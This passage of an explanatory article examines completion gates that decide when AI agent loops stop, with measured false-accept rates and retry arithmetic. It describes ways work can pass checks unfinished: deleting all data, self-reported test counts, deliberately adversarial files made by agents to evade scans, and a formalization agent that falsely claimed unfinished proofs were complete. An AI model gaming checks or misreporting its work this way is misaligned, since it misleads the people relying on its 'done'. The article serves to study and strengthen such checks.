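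The worker isn't allowed to change the gate's program or reference data, and if it does, the loop stops before the gate runs. The gate doesn't receive the worker's messages, so a persuasive message can't influence it. The software stores the worker's claim to have finished but never uses it. Claude Code's `/goal` judge, by contrast, bases its decision only on the conversation.

A gate can return three verdicts: pass, reject, and unable to judge. The choice between the last two depends on whose file caused the problem. If the worker wrote a file that the gate can't read because its format is broken, the gate should reject it and let the worker try again. If the broken file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt can't help, so the gate should return "unable to judge" and the loop should stop and report an error. The loop's author lists the protected files before the run, so the software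 can check which case applies.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule after finding that 24 of their checks returned "unable to judge" when the worker's file was empty or broken. These verdicts stopped runs that the worker could have repaired. They also removed 84 of 233 test cases from the error rates, which looked perfect because the hard cases no longer counted.

### What a budget guarantees

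A bounded loop ends as long as each attempt ends, because its attempt counter rises by one each time and never falls. With a limit of ten, the loop stops after at most ten attempts.

The proof gets harder when a job has several steps and a failure in a later step can send the work back to an earlier one. Going back restores the attempts of the steps that have to run again, so the counters no longer only rise. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit the number of returns for the whole job. If step *v* may use *m*ᵥ attempts and the job allows *R* returns, then

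$$\text{total attempts} \le (R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

Three steps with five attempts each and two returns can use at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts, which the user can calculate before starting. The steps have to share one limit on returns. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other while each still appeared to have returns left.

The counter rises whether or not the attempts achieve anything, so, like any budget, it guarantees that the loop will stop but not that the job will be finished. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' own loops, a missing setting prevented the agent from loading its configuration. The loop used its full budget and halted on every run, as the proof requires, and the log recorded four failures by an agent that had never done any work.

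A time limit stops a loop only if the code enforces it. Every loop in their catalogue had a declared time limit, but the software checked the clock only between attempts, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. After enforcing the limits, they found that 65 of their 69 loops had allowed only 60 seconds for ten attempts, although a real agent typically took about 48 seconds for one.

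### Gates that anything can pass

Even a gate that the worker can't alter can be easy to pass. One of the loops gave the worker a set of financial accounts that didn't balance. Its gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. The worker could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and nothing would be left to categorize. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

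Bhardwaj and colleagues call this defect *vacuity*, a term from formal verification for a check that passes because the thing it checks is missing. Reviewers have trouble spotting it because each condition is correct. The team fixed this gate by listing the original transactions and requiring all of them to remain. A simpler rule that the accounts mustn't be empty would have stopped a worker from deleting everything, but not from deleting only the awkward entries.

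A gate can also find no problems because its own search misses them. In one loop meant to catch invented legal citations, the gate used the same list of known law reports to find citations and to check them. F.3d wasn't on the list, so the gate didn't detect "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" as a citation and passed the invented case. Invented citations are more likely than real ones to name a series that isn't on the list.

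The other defect is *self-attestation*, where whatever is being judged supplies the value the check relies on. Suppose a gate requires zero failing tests but reads the number of failures from a file the worker wrote. The requirement is strict, but the worker can meet it by writing "0" even when tests are failing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found their real examples in the software around the gates. One rule required every passing verdict to include a reason that wasn't blank. The software checked this by calling a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a blank reason could be written to return "looks-fine", and the run ended as done with no explanation. In another case, an installer test used a stand-in for the operating environment that always reported success, so the test passed even though many real systems would have refused the installation.

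The check has to get its value from a source that the worker, or whatever else is being judged, can't control. The invented gate would have to run the tests itself. Requiring something to be present doesn't help here, because nothing is missing.

### Forty-seven defects and a clean score

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their gates accepted unfinished work by damaging files that had passed. They labeled each damaged file before running any gate on it, so a gate's result couldn't affect which cases counted. For 171 cases, a program emptied the file, filled it with blank space or replaced its contents with filler text. Five AI agents wrote another 38. The agents were shown each loop's stated purpose but not its gate, and had to produce work that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its intent. One kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the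 obligation underneath it. Another renamed a `password` field to `passwd` so that a scan for secrets would miss it.

This work exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted damaged work | 20 |
| Still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Returned "unable to judge" instead of rejecting | 11 |
| Rejected good work | 2 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 defects as vacuity, meaning that a gate passes because something is missing, but their list also includes gates that reject good work. One gate may account for several of the defects.

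After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 damaged files and rejected none of the 62 harmless variations. With only 209 cases, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of accepting damaged files is still 3.84 / (209 + 3.84), or about 1.8%.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because the designers had used the same cases to find and fix the defects. They therefore froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept each file's structure but removed its contents. For example, a data processing agreement kept all its headings but had no text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 damaged files (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

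The designers had already fixed this problem in one gate, which had accepted an operations manual containing only headings, but they hadn't made the same repair to three similar gates. The original tests couldn't reveal this because they emptied the files, which removed the headings too.

The new test first produced 21 apparent false accepts out of 67. The designers reviewed all 21 and removed seven as wrongly labelled. One of those seven loops required tests to contain no fixed waiting times. Emptying the tests also removed the waiting times, so the gate was right to pass the file. These decisions look reasonable, but the designers had also written the gates.

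Damaged files aren't a sample of what agents get wrong in practice. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) provides figures for answers that two small models produced themselves. A public check decided when to stop, and a separate set of final tests then graded every answer. Of the answers the check accepted, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests. All the answers it rejected failed too, so its false-accept rate can be put on the same scale as the others:

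| Completion check | Unfinished or wrong work | Accepted | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired gates, damage used for the repairs | 209 | 0 | At most 1.8% |
| Same gates, new kind of damage | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Public check, answers from Ornith | 64 | 25 | 39% |
| Public check, answers from Gemma | 67 | 11 | 16% |

The three measurements taken on work that wasn't used to develop the check were between 16% and 39%. They cover different tasks, so they can't be averaged, but all are far above 1.8%.

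### Ten tries at the same gate

A gate that sends the worker back after each rejection gives unfinished work several chances to pass. Suppose the worker never finishes the job but submits something different each time, and the gate wrongly accepts each submission with probability α, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *m* attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

| Attempts | α = 1.8% | α = 23.3% |
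|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 93.0% |

With ten attempts, the gate passes about one in six hopeless jobs even at the lower error rate, and nearly all of them at 23.3%. The limit on attempts guarantees that the agent stops, but it therefore also affects how far a "done" can be trusted. Reports of the gate's error rate usually leave out the number of attempts.

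The calculation is pessimistic if the worker can do the job. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the gate always accepts finished work, and α is 23.3%. A single attempt produces an accepted success 30% of the time and a false accept 0.7 × 23.3% = 16.3% of the time. With ten attempts, these rise to about 65% and 35%, but the share of accepted work that is unfinished stays at about 35%. Retries do the most damage on jobs that the worker can't do at all, because any accept on those jobs is false.

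The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that attempts are independent. These gates are fixed programs, so a worker that submits the same file ten times gets the same verdict ten times, and the calculation applies only if its attempts differ. The worker also learns something about the gate from each rejection, as it does with hidden tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore expect that the error rate may rise from one attempt to the next, though they haven't collected enough data to test this. If it does rise, the table is too optimistic.

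A designer can allow fewer attempts, or grade the accepted result once with a different check whose result the worker never sees. At the least, any stated error rate should cover the whole run. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), on a robot that takes measurements for inspections, does this by including in its error bound every authorised attempt that could support a requirement.

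### Who writes the requirements

| | Evidence-Carrying Termination | Bounded Loops |
|---|---|---|
| What the program inspects | The answer and the record of tool results | The files that the worker leaves |
| Who writes the requirements | The author of the contract | The author of the gate |
| What it has to trust | The contract, the adapter and the tools' data | The gate, its reference data and the list of protected files |
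| What happens after a refusal | The agent receives reason codes and continues | The worker tries again within the budget |
| Work that suits it | Answers computed from retrieved data | Files that a program can test |

ECT fits the refund question because the answer is a calculation on known records. It cannot directly check whether a repaired program runs. A bounded loop could check the program by running its tests, but if it received the number 125 in a file, its gate would need an independent way to find the right answer. A designer could combine the two designs by having a gate check certificates, but somebody would still have to write the contract.

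Both designs keep the agent from changing the requirements during a run, but neither can detect missing requirements. Complete requirements are hard to write even in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Xie, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Math Foundation Formalization Agent*, report that in early trials their agent claimed success when some theorems were still unproved, or because a separate test file had compiled. They added checks that the right file compiles and that each requested theorem has a finished proof. The checker for proof tasks still doesn't reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file, so an agent might be able to assume what it was supposed to prove.

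Having models write the checks would save a lot of work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested this and found that most wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every case they were tested on, finished or not. In one batch, 68 to 75 of the 222 checks did this under each condition. In a bounded loop, such a check never accepts bad work, but the worker uses its whole budget every time.

It is worse if the check misses the same errors as the worker. If one model writes both the program and its check, it may leave a case out of the program and also fail to test for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates are independent in that the worker can't change them, but the two may still make the same mistakes. In related work, the researchers found that when one copy of a model handed work to another, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

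Giving the stopping decision to a program can also reduce performance when the agent already judges well when to stop. *HESP* (2026) studied agents that investigate computer security alerts, with a controller that ended the investigation once it rated the evidence sufficient. The controller raised completion from 8.3% to 69.4% of cases for one model that rarely reached a conclusion by itself, but lowered it by 1 to 8 percentage points for models that already concluded reliably. ECT and a gate may not cause the same loss, because they can only keep a run from being marked complete, whereas this controller could end one early.

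### Goals that don't fit

Neither design can directly express goals such as "write an essay that will persuade my neighbour" or "make the website pleasant to use". No tool result establishes that the essay is persuasive, and no program can measure its persuasiveness from the file. Neither design can directly express open-ended requests such as "find everything wrong with this contract" either, because the record of a search cannot show whether the agent missed anything.

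Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that many requirements that seem to need judgement can be turned into checks a program can run. They reserved a category for requirements that no program could decide, but then managed to write a check for each of the four they had put in it. The category is now empty, although they doubt it will stay empty. In their catalogue, "prose is readable" became "sentences average at most 25 words". They admit that this is only a proxy, and nonsense written in short sentences would pass.

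They also allow a language model to judge what the program can't, but both must approve. However bad the judge is, it can't get an attempt accepted if the program refuses it. It can still reject good work, which sends the worker back for another attempt. For the essay, the program might check the length and the judge the argument. An essay of the right length with an unconvincing argument would still pass if the judge were persuaded by it.
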